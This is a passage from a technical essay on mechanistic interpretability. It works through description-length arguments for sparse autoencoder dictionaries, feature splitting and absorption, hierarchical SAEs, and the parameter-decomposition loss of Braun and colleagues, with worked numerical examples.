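$$(0.1 - q) + (0.1 - q) + q = 0.2 - q$$

which is lower whenever A and B ever occur together. Anyone who minimizes L0 will therefore always add the third latent.

We count bits by adding up the latents' entropies, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs. Two latents take $2H(0.1)$ bits and three take $2H(0.1-q) + H(q)$.

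| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If A and B are independent, the third latent makes the description slightly longer. The two dictionaries give equally long descriptions when A and B co-occur on just under 2.5% of inputs, which means about a quarter of red things are triangles (a correlation of 0.16). When A and B co-occur more often than that, the third latent saves bits.

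In the forum version of their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish this from splitting they consider desirable, such as replacing a latent for mathematical terminology with separate latents for quantifiers and category theory. Their example of undesirable splitting is a dictionary with dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. They also point out that if the width is fixed, "red triangle" takes a slot that could go to a direction the dictionary doesn't yet cover. A new direction would reduce the error, so the correlation needed to justify "red triangle" is higher than the table suggests.

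The bit count only measures how often things occur together, though. If 80% of the red things in a dataset were triangles, the merged latent would take fewer bits even if the network handled colour and shape separately. Methods that work on the weights can test whether it does.

The rough sparse-list formula doesn't resist splitting, because it gives every latent an address of the same length. In the GPT-2 example, an address takes 14.6 bits, and adding one latent to the dictionary of 25,000 lengthens all the addresses on a token by only 0.004 bits in total. Adding a merged latent would therefore shorten the description if its pair co-occurred on more than about one token in 3,900. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 2% of tokens co-occur on one in 2,500, which is often enough for the formula to favor adding a merged latent. We need the entropies to get any resistance to splitting.

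### The preference comes from separate codes

With either dictionary, the receiver learns which of four cases holds: A alone, B alone, both or neither. A sender who coded all the latents jointly would therefore need the same number of bits with either one, namely the entropy of those four cases. This is 0.938 bits when A and B are independent and 0.680 bits when they co-occur on 8% of inputs. Under ideal compression, the length of this code gives no reason to prefer one dictionary over the other.

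The difference in the table arises because we code each latent without looking at the others. The total is then

$$\sum_i H(z_i) = H(z_1, \dots, z_n) + T$$

where $T$ is the number of bits wasted by ignoring the dependence between latents. With independent features, the original two latents waste nothing. The three latents waste 0.016 bits, because they exclude one another and the code doesn't use that fact. At 8% co-occurrence, the two latents waste 0.258 bits and the three waste 0.006.

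The joint entropy is the same for every dictionary that carries the same information, so choosing the fewest bits here means choosing the latents that are closest to statistically independent. This preference comes from the requirement of independent additivity, and compression alone would not produce it. It still seems sensible for latents that people will read one at a time.

### Animals and birds

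The second case is a hierarchy. Suppose 10% of inputs involve an animal, including 5% that involve a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues expect a conventional SAE to learn one latent for birds and another for other animals. At most one of them is active on any input, so L0 averages 0.1. They instead propose a code that first sends whether there is an animal and, only if there is, sends whether it is a bird.

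Why is this code never longer? Write $A$ for animal, $B$ for bird and $G$ for generic animal. The pair $(A, B)$ and the pair $(G, B)$ both identify the same three outcomes, so their joint entropies are equal. The chain rule of entropy splits the first into the cost of $A$ plus the cost of $B$ once $A$ is known. Coding $G$ and $B$ separately can only match or exceed their joint entropy:

$$H(A) + p_A\,H(p_{B|A}) = H(A,B) = H(G,B) \le H(G) + H(B)$$

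Here $p_{B|A}$, the share of animals that are birds, is one half. The left side is 0.469 + 0.1 = 0.569 bits, and the right side is 0.573 bits.

The L0 of the hierarchical version is $p_A + p_B = 0.15$, because both latents are active on a bird. (The paper prints it as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.6 here because it uses the frequency of birds among animals instead of among all inputs.) So the hierarchical version has a higher L0 and a shorter description, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say, but the saving is under 1%. For rare features the saving is roughly $p_B\,p_G/\ln 2$ bits, so it shrinks much faster than the description as features get rarer. If animals and birds were ten times rarer, the saving would be 0.04%. Even with fifty equally common kinds of animal instead of two, the saving would be only 0.007 bits.

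Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only the first two rows of the next table. The third row matters more for actual SAEs.

| Latents | Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generic animal" and "bird" | Separate | 0.10 | 0.573 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | "Bird" only after "animal" | 0.15 | 0.569 |
| "Animal" and "bird" | Separate | 0.15 | 0.755 |

Most people would probably prefer a dictionary in which "animal" is active on every animal. Under separate codes, which the MDL-SAE selection procedure uses by default, that dictionary takes about a third more bits than one in which "animal" is inactive on birds. Bits and L0 are both lower for the less natural dictionary. The hierarchical dictionary has the shorter description only if the code contains the hierarchy, and Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the encoder and decoder would both have to share it explicitly.

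### When latents also have values

Real latents vary in strength when active, so the code must also include their values. If each value takes 7 bits, as in the GPT-2 calculation, both results reverse. For independent A and B, two latents take 0.938 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.338 bits and three take 0.954 + 0.19 × 7 = 2.284 bits. The third latent shortens the code whenever each value takes more than 1.6 bits. For the animals, the separate "generic animal" and "bird" latents take 1.273 bits and the hierarchical code takes 1.619 bits. The hierarchical code is shorter only when each value takes less than 0.08 bits.

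But these comparisons aren't fair, because the versions with fewer active latents also send less information. A red triangle may be strongly red and faintly triangular, and a single value for "red triangle" can't record both strengths. Suppose the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, and that $v_A$ and $v_B$ are perpendicular and have length one. The merged latent's error is smallest when its value is the average of the two strengths. Even then, the average squared error is 1/12 on each red triangle, or 0.00083 per input, however finely we round the value. The two-latent dictionary gets below that error with five levels per value, at a total of 1.40 bits. So the argument against splitting independent features still holds at a fixed and reasonably strict tolerance.

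The disagreement disappears if the two features' strengths always keep the same ratio. One value is then enough to encode both strengths, and the merged latent saves 7 bits each time. Merging seems acceptable here, since the fixed ratio is itself a regularity in the data.

A "red triangle" latent could also be a plane instead of a single direction, so that it carries two values. Both dictionaries then need the same number of values, and the differences between them are the same as for on-off features. The same holds for the hierarchy. If the strengths of "animal" and "bird" are independent, both versions need two values for a bird, and if the strengths move together, neither needs more than one. The hierarchical code keeps its 0.004-bit advantage in both cases.

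Some evidence suggests that latents with several values suit real activations. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries made of small blocks of directions, in which one address activates a whole block. It counted the bits needed to describe activations of DINOv3, a vision model, at a fixed error. The best type of block code took fewer bits than the ordinary SAE at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested, and the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that when a feature has more dimensions than the number of active latents an SAE may use, the SAE can reach a low error only by splitting the feature, covering it with many separate directions.

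### Two explanations with the same L0

The values of the latents also matter when two descriptions are equally sparse and equally accurate. If a dictionary contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - 3f_1$, the activation $f_1 + f_2$ also equals $4f_1 + f_3$. Both descriptions use two latents and have no error, so sparsity and reconstruction error don't distinguish between them, even if $f_2$ and $f_3$ have quite different meanings. An SAE's encoder will output one of them, but a different encoder for the same dictionary could output the other. In this sense, a standard SAE leaves the explanation of an activation undefined, which is sometimes called the choosing problem.

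Two descriptions with the same number of active features usually differ in bit length. Suppose $f_2$ and $f_3$ are equally common and take the same number of bits to send, and that $f_1$, when active, takes the value 1 half the time and the value 4 one time in 64. Sending a 1 takes one bit and sending a 4 takes six, so the first description, in which $f_1$ is 1, is five bits shorter.

Giving frequent values short codewords helps only partly, because the frequencies depend on the encoder. If an encoder routinely output $4f_1 + f_3$, 4 would be a typical value for $f_1$ and would get a short codeword. We would therefore have to compare the total bits each encoder needs for the whole dataset, not for single activations, and two encoders could still need nearly the same number.

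### Feature absorption

SAEs trained on language models do lose parent latents in the way the "generic animal" example suggests. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that is active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word is active. The decoder vector of the "short" latent contains only a small component of the "starts with S" direction, but the latent's value is about five times as large, so it supplies roughly the usual amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

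Feature absorption is worse than ordinary feature splitting in one respect, which is that it is harder to notice. If a feature splits into one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase L, both are easy to find and label. With absorption, a latent might detect "starts with S, except for some words", and it looks correct until someone checks the exceptions.

Their toy model, which has four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents, shows the cause. Feature 0 occurs on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When all four occur independently, the SAE recovers them. When feature 1 can occur only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 does not activate if feature 1 is present, and the vector of the latent for feature 1 becomes $f_0 + f_1$.

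To prove that training rewards this, Chanin and colleagues define a degree of absorption $\delta$, from 0 to 1. The child's vector becomes $f_1 + \delta f_0$, and the parent's latent takes the value $1-\delta$ when the child is present. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the L1 penalty is proportional to

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent only}}$$

With the toy frequencies, the L1 penalty falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. If we rescale the child's vector to length one, its latent must be 1.41, and the penalty still falls, to 0.27. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but *C²R* (2026) proves that they have the same incentive, because absorption frees one of the $k$ latents for something else.

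Minimizing bits does not prevent absorption if each feature is coded separately. With the same frequencies, and treating the features as on or off, separate codes take 1.098 bits if the parent stays active and 1.008 bits under full absorption. A code that keeps the parent active and sends the child's state only when the parent is on takes 0.992 bits.

When the strength of feature 0, the parent, varied, Chanin and colleagues found only partial absorption. With both features at full strength, the parent's latent had a value of 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. At a parent strength of 0.75, the latent was inactive. The weak activation acts as a correction, because the child latent's single value can't represent the strengths of both features.

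All of the hundreds of SAEs they tested showed absorption, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. They chose the thresholds by inspection.

### When sparsity is too tight for exact reconstruction

In all of these cases, the less natural dictionary reconstructs as well as the natural one. If L0 is too low, the less natural dictionary can reconstruct better, as in the 50-feature experiment of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They also ran a smaller experiment with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. Feature 0 was positively correlated with the other four, with no hierarchy. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the right features. They then initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary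 and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took in a piece of feature 0, or a negative piece when the correlations were negative.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should drop the distinctions between children altogether. They also call this absorption, although here the parent replaces the children, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' cases the child silences the parent. Suppose $k$ children are present, each with the vector $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction and $r_i$ is what distinguishes that child. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, coding the children exactly costs $k\lambda$. Using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

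$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 with two children and 0.31 with five. A strict error tolerance would prevent the switch, because it doesn't let us trade error for sparsity.

The formula matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that test evaluated the two strategies by direct calculation, so it mostly checks the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs, which switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings, and this result is more informative. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, they measured whether dictionary vectors lay closer to the parent or to the children in families of related words. On held-out families, this measure correlated with the predicted ordering at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. They developed it after finding that family size dominated their preregistered measure,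 so I would put more weight on the held-out result than on the rest.

### Do hierarchical SAEs fix it?

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the nested Russian dolls, change the training objective. They choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$ and require the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

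plus the usual term for dead latents. If "animal" is among the early latents and "bird" among the later ones, the early group has to reconstruct birds without "bird". Turning "animal" off on birds would then increase the loss.

On toy data with a known tree of features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child feature was present, while the parent latent in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including names. In the 1,000-latent version, the matching latent didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka training led to much less of this absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that this training doesn't ensure that separate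 runs find the same latents.

A bit count with separate codes could well reject such an SAE, because a parent that stays active adds bits, as the 0.755 in the table shows, and the reconstruction is also worse at equal L0. To credit the Matryoshka SAE for its structure, we would need to know which latent is the parent of which, and *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical SAEs don't provide this. One could estimate the tree afterwards from how often latents are active together, but no published comparison seems to have counted bits that way.

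Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) estimated such trees in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, though they didn't count bits. They trained six types of SAE on image representations from three models and linked latents by how likely one is to be active when another is. Even ordinary TopK SAEs contained sensible groups, but most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size. On CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, it had 1,147 latents at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the TopK SAE. One of its trees put swimming pools and billiard tables under a "pool" latent, presumably because the captions use the same word for both.

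Building a hierarchy into an SAE didn't guarantee a meaningful one. An SAE with a fixed tree made parents and children active together as designed, but the children were often no more specific than their parents. Success on toy data didn't reliably carry over either. The Matching Pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained in the activation. *Tree SAE* reports that the Matching Pursuit SAE recovers a toy hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs can't fully reconstruct. On CLIP, Grandien and colleagues got no hierarchy from it when they linked latents that tend to be active together, because its similar latents are rarely active at the same time. Linking latents by a different similarity measure produced a hierarchy, but not a meaningful one.

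They also found that Matryoshka training reduces all-or-nothing absorption but leaves what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but its value falls as the child's rises. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent values may be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent values. A code that sends children only after their parents wouldn't detect soft absorption from which latents are active, since both are active and only their values have changed.

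## Why would compressing the computation give few active mechanisms per input?

A bit count for activations can't show whether a network's later layers handle colour and shape separately, because it leaves out those layers' weights. Braun and colleagues propose counting the pieces of the weights that a network needs on each input. If most of the network's mechanisms are inactive on any one input, then splitting the weights by mechanism gives a short list of needed pieces, so searching for the split with the shortest list is a way of searching for the mechanisms.

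In the AXRP podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, who helped develop the method, describes activations as the results of computations and parameters as closer to the computations themselves.

### What a short code for activations can leave out

The essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description, in bits, of the activation vectors at each layer. Features of the model give the simplest causal graph of the network, with a node for each feature and an edge wherever one feature helps compute another.

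Compressing the data can give a different result from compressing the computation when the data have structure that the network doesn't use. Suppose every input $(x, y)$ in a dataset lies on one complicated curve, but the network treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. We could give each input a short code, a single number for its position along the curve, but the network doesn't use that position in its computation. In a variant, an SAE covers a curve in ten dimensions with 500 latents, one for each short segment, while the later layers read the same space through 100 directions that are coarse in most places and fine in a few. The activations don't show where the fine ones are. SAEs trained on different datasets also find noticeably different features in the same network, according to the essay.

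The usual quality checks may not detect this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores for SAE latents do not separate trained transformers from random ones. A good score can therefore come from the data or the architecture, even if the network has learned nothing.

Different weights can also produce the same activations. Suppose $y$ always equals $x$ in the data, and compare three networks whose hidden unit computes $x + y$, $2x$ or $2y$. The unit takes the same value in all three networks on every input in the data, so any given code for its activations has the same length in all three. But the first network uses both inputs and the other two use only one each, so the units' values would differ on any input where $y$ does not equal $x$. The weights on $x$ and $y$, which are (1, 1), (2, 0)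 and (0, 2), distinguish the three networks.

Some directions in activation space matter only because of how later layers use them. In one example, ten ReLU neurons each receive the same number $x$, and a weighted sum of their outputs approximates $x^2$. Later layers receive only that sum, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space affects them. The shortest code for the ten activations sends only $x$, and nothing in the activations would lead an SAE or a principal component analysis to pick out the direction that carries $x^2$. In this small case we could read the direction off the output weights. The essay's larger version is a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The ten-dimensional subspaces then overlap, so we can no longer easily read the important directions off the output weights.

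### The case for activations

These examples show how activation methods could go wrong, but the essay acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument. Several readers defended the methods in the comments. One pointed out that changing a feature during a forward pass and seeing whether the output changes helps to distinguish a feature the network uses from one that exists only in the data. The authors replied that a direction that is only close to the right one may also pass this test.

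Another reader valued SAEs as translations into human concepts. If an SAE finds a "red square" latent, we learn that the network represents redness and squareness, which is useful even if the network handles the two separately. On this view, it matters little whether the network uses the combined concept or the separate ones, since it doesn't use English concepts anyway. A safety argument also supports this view. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B reveal little about whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are, and the same weights could be safe on one problem and dangerous on another. Decomposing the weights doesn't tell us what A and B are, so someone still has to look at the inputs on which each piece is active.

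Transcoders are the strongest counterexample to a sharp division between activations and computation. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder latent reads one direction and writes another, so the latents describe a map from input to output. The Apollo essay counts transcoders as a step in the right direction, but they can still pick up structure from the data. For example, if a layer only rotates a plane, and the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder can learn a separate latent to map each segment of the curve to the rotated segment, even though the layer applies the same rotation to all of them.

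Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this problem to the transcoder's architecture. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can represent functions that the original layer could not. They prefer to use pieces of the original weights because any sum of these pieces is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats a transcoder as a special case of parameter decomposition, because each latent amounts to a rank-one matrix with a gate that controls when it is used. Cao and colleagues note that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which pieces the network uses on real data, so their method learns features and weight components together to narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues' criterion also depends on data, because it counts the components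 active on each training input. The disagreement between the two approaches is therefore more about what the message should describe than about whether to look at activations.

### Counting the components in use

Braun and colleagues flatten all the weights of a network into one long vector $\theta^*$. A parameter component $P_c$ is a vector of the same length, and the components must sum to the weights:

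$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

A component may have nonzero entries in a single matrix or in several layers, and it doesn't have to line up with neurons or attention heads.

For each input $x$, every component has an attribution $A_c(x)$, which estimates how much the component affects the output. The estimate uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If the network has a single output $f$, the attribution is

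$$A_c(x) = \left|\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot P_c\right|$$

which approximates the change in the output if someone removed the component. With several outputs, Braun and colleagues take the root mean square of these values. A component with zero attribution is inactive on that input. (A gradient can mislead about a full removal, so they also want the output to survive partial removal of the inactive components in any combination.)

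Take the simplest case first, in which each component is a rank-one matrix in one layer. To report the attributions on $x$, the sender can use the same kind of sparse list as for SAE latents. With $L_0$ nonzero attributions of $\alpha$ bits each, the list takes

$$L_0\,(\alpha + \log_2 C)$$

bits, compared with $C\alpha$ for a dense list. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per attribution, four active components take 72 bits instead of 8,192. For a given $C$ and $\alpha$, minimising the sparse list simply means minimising the average number of active components.

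Real mechanisms may need more than one rank. Rotating a vector within a plane, for example, takes a matrix of rank two. We can write it as a sum of two rank-one matrices that are always active together. As two components, they take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits whenever they are active. As one component they need only one address, so they take $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$. Allowing components of any rank, spread over any number of layers $l$, gives the idealised loss:

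$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

or, collecting the terms,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \log_2 C \times (\text{number active}) + \alpha \times (\text{total rank active})$$

Training needs smooth substitutes for both counts, because neither has a useful gradient.

The rank term rules out the trivial decomposition in which the whole network is a single component. Exactly one component would then be active on every input, and its address would take $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. With the rank term, the description length for each input also counts every rank in that component, which is every rank in the network. Splitting off pieces that most inputs don't need lowers the total description length.

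The loss counts components per input and hardly restricts how many exist in total. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why, suggesting that a decomposition should be penalised for needing six components if one input uses 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6. Sharkey answered that the total should be small too, and that he expected training to make inputs share components. Filan replied that he couldn't see where the training step rewards sharing. They settled on an explanation that assumes what it is meant to explain, which is that if both inputs really use the same parts of the network, training will pull both sets of components towards those parts.

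The idealised loss gives only a weak incentive to share components, because it depends on the total number of components, $C$, through $\log_2 C$. Halving $C$ saves one bit per active component. Faithfulness, which requires the components to sum to the network's weights, gives a stronger incentive, since two full copies of a mechanism would add up to twice the mechanism and another component would have to cancel the excess. It also makes sense not to penalise $C$ heavily, because a network that has memorised a million facts needs a great many components but can use very few at a time.

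Braun and colleagues expect the number of components to be limited anyway, to roughly the number of weights, because a network can't store an unlimited number of separate mechanisms. A component's address would then need at most about 25 bits in the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, which has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings. An SAE's dictionary has no such limit on its size. A related argument suggests that mechanisms should have low rank. If most had high rank, the weights wouldn't have room for more mechanisms than neurons.

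### When do two pieces count as one mechanism?

The same loss determines when two rank-one pieces should become one component. Suppose each piece is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs and both are active on a fraction $q$. Kept apart, they take on average

$$2p\,(\log_2 C + \alpha)$$

bits per input. A merged component has rank two and is active whenever either piece is, which happens on a fraction $2p - q$ of inputs. It takes

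$$(2p - q)\,(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$$

Merging saves the address on the inputs that use both pieces, but on inputs that use only one, the message now includes the other piece's attribution as well. Setting the second expression below the first and cancelling $2p\log_2 C$ leaves $2p\alpha < q(\log_2 C + 2\alpha)$, or

$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}$$

The left side is the probability that one piece is active given that the other is. (The calculation ignores the slight shortening of every address when $C$ falls by one.)

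With 1,024 components and 8 bits per attribution, the threshold is 0.615. Suppose two pieces are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they are both active on 1% of inputs, and merging them raises the description length from 3.60 bits to 4.94. If they are both active on 8% of inputs, merging them lowers it from 3.60 bits to 3.12.

| Bits per attribution ($\alpha$) | Merging threshold, 1,024 components | Merging threshold, 1,048,576 components |
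|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

At $\alpha = 0$, rank adds nothing to the description length, so merging any two components that are ever active on the same input shortens the description. Components that are never active together can merge too, because a smaller $C$ shortens the remaining addresses. Merging continues until only one component is left, the network's whole weight vector, and the description is zero bits long.

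As $\alpha$ grows, the threshold approaches 1. Braun and colleagues state that all components become rank one in the limit. That is right for pieces that sometimes act alone. But when pieces are always active together, merging them saves one address per use at any finite $\alpha$, so a rotation in a plane would stay in one piece. This saving becomes negligible relative to the description length of the attributions only in the limit itself.

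The threshold for merging also rises with the rank of the pieces. If their ranks total $R$, the threshold is $\alpha R/(\alpha R + \log_2 C)$, which is 0.89 at $R = 10$ with the other numbers unchanged. Large components therefore form only from pieces that are nearly always active together. If one piece is active only when a more common piece is, as with "bird" and "animal", merging shortens the description when the rarer piece is active on more than $\alpha/(\alpha + \log_2 C)$ (44% here) of the inputs that activate the more common one. A specific mechanism can therefore be merged into a more general one simply because the dataset contains many inputs that use it.

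These thresholds all assume that a merged component's rank is the sum of its pieces' ranks, which isn't always true. Two rank-one matrices that read from the same direction, or write to the same direction, sum to another rank-one matrix. The merged component then needs no extra attribution, so merging always shortens the description, however unrelated the pieces are. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of width 21 and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight, and each group sums to a single rank-one matrix. Under the idealised loss, keeping the 64 circuits apart takes $6 + \alpha$ bits per input in each matrix, while the eight sums take only $3 + \alpha$, even though each sum mixes eight circuits together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions, where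 one subcomponent took part in two unrelated computations, and they added a separate penalty to counter it.

### Dense activations, few operations

A layer's activations and its computation can have very different description lengths. Suppose the layer receives a vector $x$ of 1,024 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. These vectors have no sparse structure for an SAE to find. Encoding one at 8 bits per number takes 8,192 bits.

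The layer has 1,024 ReLU neurons. Neuron $c$ reads along a direction $w_c$ of length one and writes along a direction $u_c$. The reading directions are all perpendicular, and the writing directions are linearly independent. Each neuron has a threshold of 2.66:

$$y = \sum_{c=1}^{1024} u_c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_c \cdot x - 2.66)$$

A standard normal variable exceeds 2.66 about 0.39% of the time, so an input turns on four of the 1,024 neurons on average.

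Suppose each component consists of one neuron's reading and writing weights. It has rank one in each of two matrices, so an active component takes 10 bits for its address and 16 for its attributions, and four active components take 104 bits. The other 1,020 contribute nothing. We could multiply their weights by any factor between 0 and 1 without changing the output, because their inputs to the ReLU would stay negative.

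If we remove the ReLUs and the thresholds, the layer computes $y = \sum_c u_c\,(w_c \cdot x)$. It receives the same vectors, which still take 8,192 bits to describe, but all 1,024 operations now affect the output on almost every input. Listing the operations separately takes 26,624 bits. Treating the layer as one component takes 16,384 bits because it needs no addresses, and no way of dividing the layer takes fewer.

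| | With ReLU and thresholds | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Activation entering the layer | 8,192 bits | 8,192 bits |
| Operations in use | 4 on average | 1,024 |
| Shortest description of the components found here | 104 bits | 16,384 bits |

The example counts against activation methods that encode only the vectors entering the layer, because no such code could distinguish the two layers. But an SAE trained on the hidden neurons would easily find the four active ones, and a transcoder could copy the first layer exactly.

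### Where the sparsity comes from

Minimising description length finds few active mechanisms in one of these layers and a single large mechanism in the other. It gives a sparse description only if the network's computation is already sparse, which Bushnaq and colleagues assume. They mention two ways in which weights can go unused on an input. The activation may have no component in directions that a matrix reads from, or a ReLU may set a neuron's output to zero.

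Their own decomposition gives some support. It divides the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into rank-one subcomponents. Of the 9,972 that are ever used, an average token needs 205. But the training procedure penalises active subcomponents and tolerates some error. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as needed raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so some of the sparsity may come from dropping subcomponents that matter a little. If the error tolerance is loose enough, minimising bits will make any network look sparse, including the layer without ReLUs.

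A strict tolerance also causes a problem, because exact zeros are rare in real networks. A mechanism that isn't needed may still add a little noise to the output, and it then adds the same number of bits to the idealised loss as an important one. Bushnaq and colleagues regard leaving out such mechanisms as a trade-off that makes the description much shorter while keeping it correct in almost all the cases people care about. They suggest that a future method could learn a cut-off for each subcomponent, so the same decomposition would give both short, rough descriptions and long, accurate ones.

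The loss also assumes that mechanisms add up in weight space, so that subtracting an unused mechanism's vector removes it. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity. They found that it approximately holds in their small test networks, and regard it as an open empirical question for larger ones.

Theories of computation in superposition predict that few mechanisms are active on each input, without relying on description length. They predict this because a layer can run more circuits than it has neurons if few are active on any input and the interference stays small. In the constructions that Braun and colleagues cite, the circuits also add up linearly in weight space.

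### Who receives the message?

After Braun and colleagues announced their method online, a reader questioned the $2\alpha$ in the description length of a rank-two component. The reader argued that if the component is either active or inactive, one attribution is enough to specify its state, whatever its rank, so the message should take $\log_2 C + \alpha$ bits.

The correction matters because if rank doesn't affect the length of the message, merging components always shortens it, and the shortest description treats the whole network as one component. The rank penalty would still be a sensible addition, as the reader acknowledged, but it would no longer follow from counting bits.

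One of the developers replied that the loss is meant to encode a separate attribution for each rank-one piece. A component's attribution is indeed computed by summing those of its pieces. But the developer conceded that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. If Alice only needs to know which components to switch on, Bob could add up the attributions before sending them. So Alice must want the separate attributions for something other than running a sparser version of the network. Perhaps she is studying how effects pass through the network, and wants Bob to do the heavy computation and send her a summary that takes little computing to unpack. The developer hadn't settled on an answer.

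Behind this lies a more general objection. A receiver who has the weights and the input can run the network and compute every activation and attribution, so there is nothing left to send. Why, then, should the length of the message affect how we divide the weights? The reader's intuition was that it shouldn't. (Descriptions of activations face the same question, since a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can recompute them from the text.)

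Bushnaq and colleagues later gave a more definite answer. They use essentially the same loss to group rank-one subcomponents into larger components, and they describe two kinds of receiver. The first receives descriptions for a whole dataset, so the sender transmits the dictionary of components once and then, for each input, the addresses of the active components, at $\log_2 C$ bits each. The second receives the description of a single input and has no dictionary, so the sender must transmit the weights of the active components themselves, and the description length grows with their rank.

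This explains why rank should count. The receiver of a single description can't recompute anything, because it doesn't have the network. The receiver with the dictionary could still run the network, so the message mainly saves it the work of finding out which components matter. Bushnaq and colleagues justify both lengths by assuming that people find longer causal graphs harder to follow, and can combine explanations of different inputs more easily when those explanations reuse the same components. They also call the length of the weights in use a proxy, because they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself.

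In the new account, $\alpha$ is no longer the number of bits in an attribution but sets how much the second receiver matters relative to the first. If we took the two lengths literally and weighted them equally, almost nothing would merge. A rank-one piece of one of the model's 768-by-3,072 matrices has 3,840 numbers, or 30,720 bits at 8 bits each, while an address among 9,972 subcomponents takes 13.3 bits, so the merging threshold would be 0.9998.

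Bushnaq and colleagues instead treat $\alpha$ as adjustable, and suggest thinking about it by starting with the overlap at which two pieces should merge and solving the merging formula for $\alpha$. Someone who wants pieces to merge when each is active on at least 90% of the other's inputs would set $\alpha$ to about 60. The person choosing $\alpha$ therefore decides how much overlap makes two pieces one mechanism, and the same threshold is used in the bit count across the network.

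## How is the bit count turned into a loss that can be trained?

Gradient descent can't minimise the idealised description length directly, because a small change in a component's weights almost never changes the number of active components or their ranks, and when it does, these values jump. Three successive methods therefore minimise smooth substitutes. These differ from the bit count in ways that affect which decomposition training finds.

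### A fixed number of components and a soft version of rank

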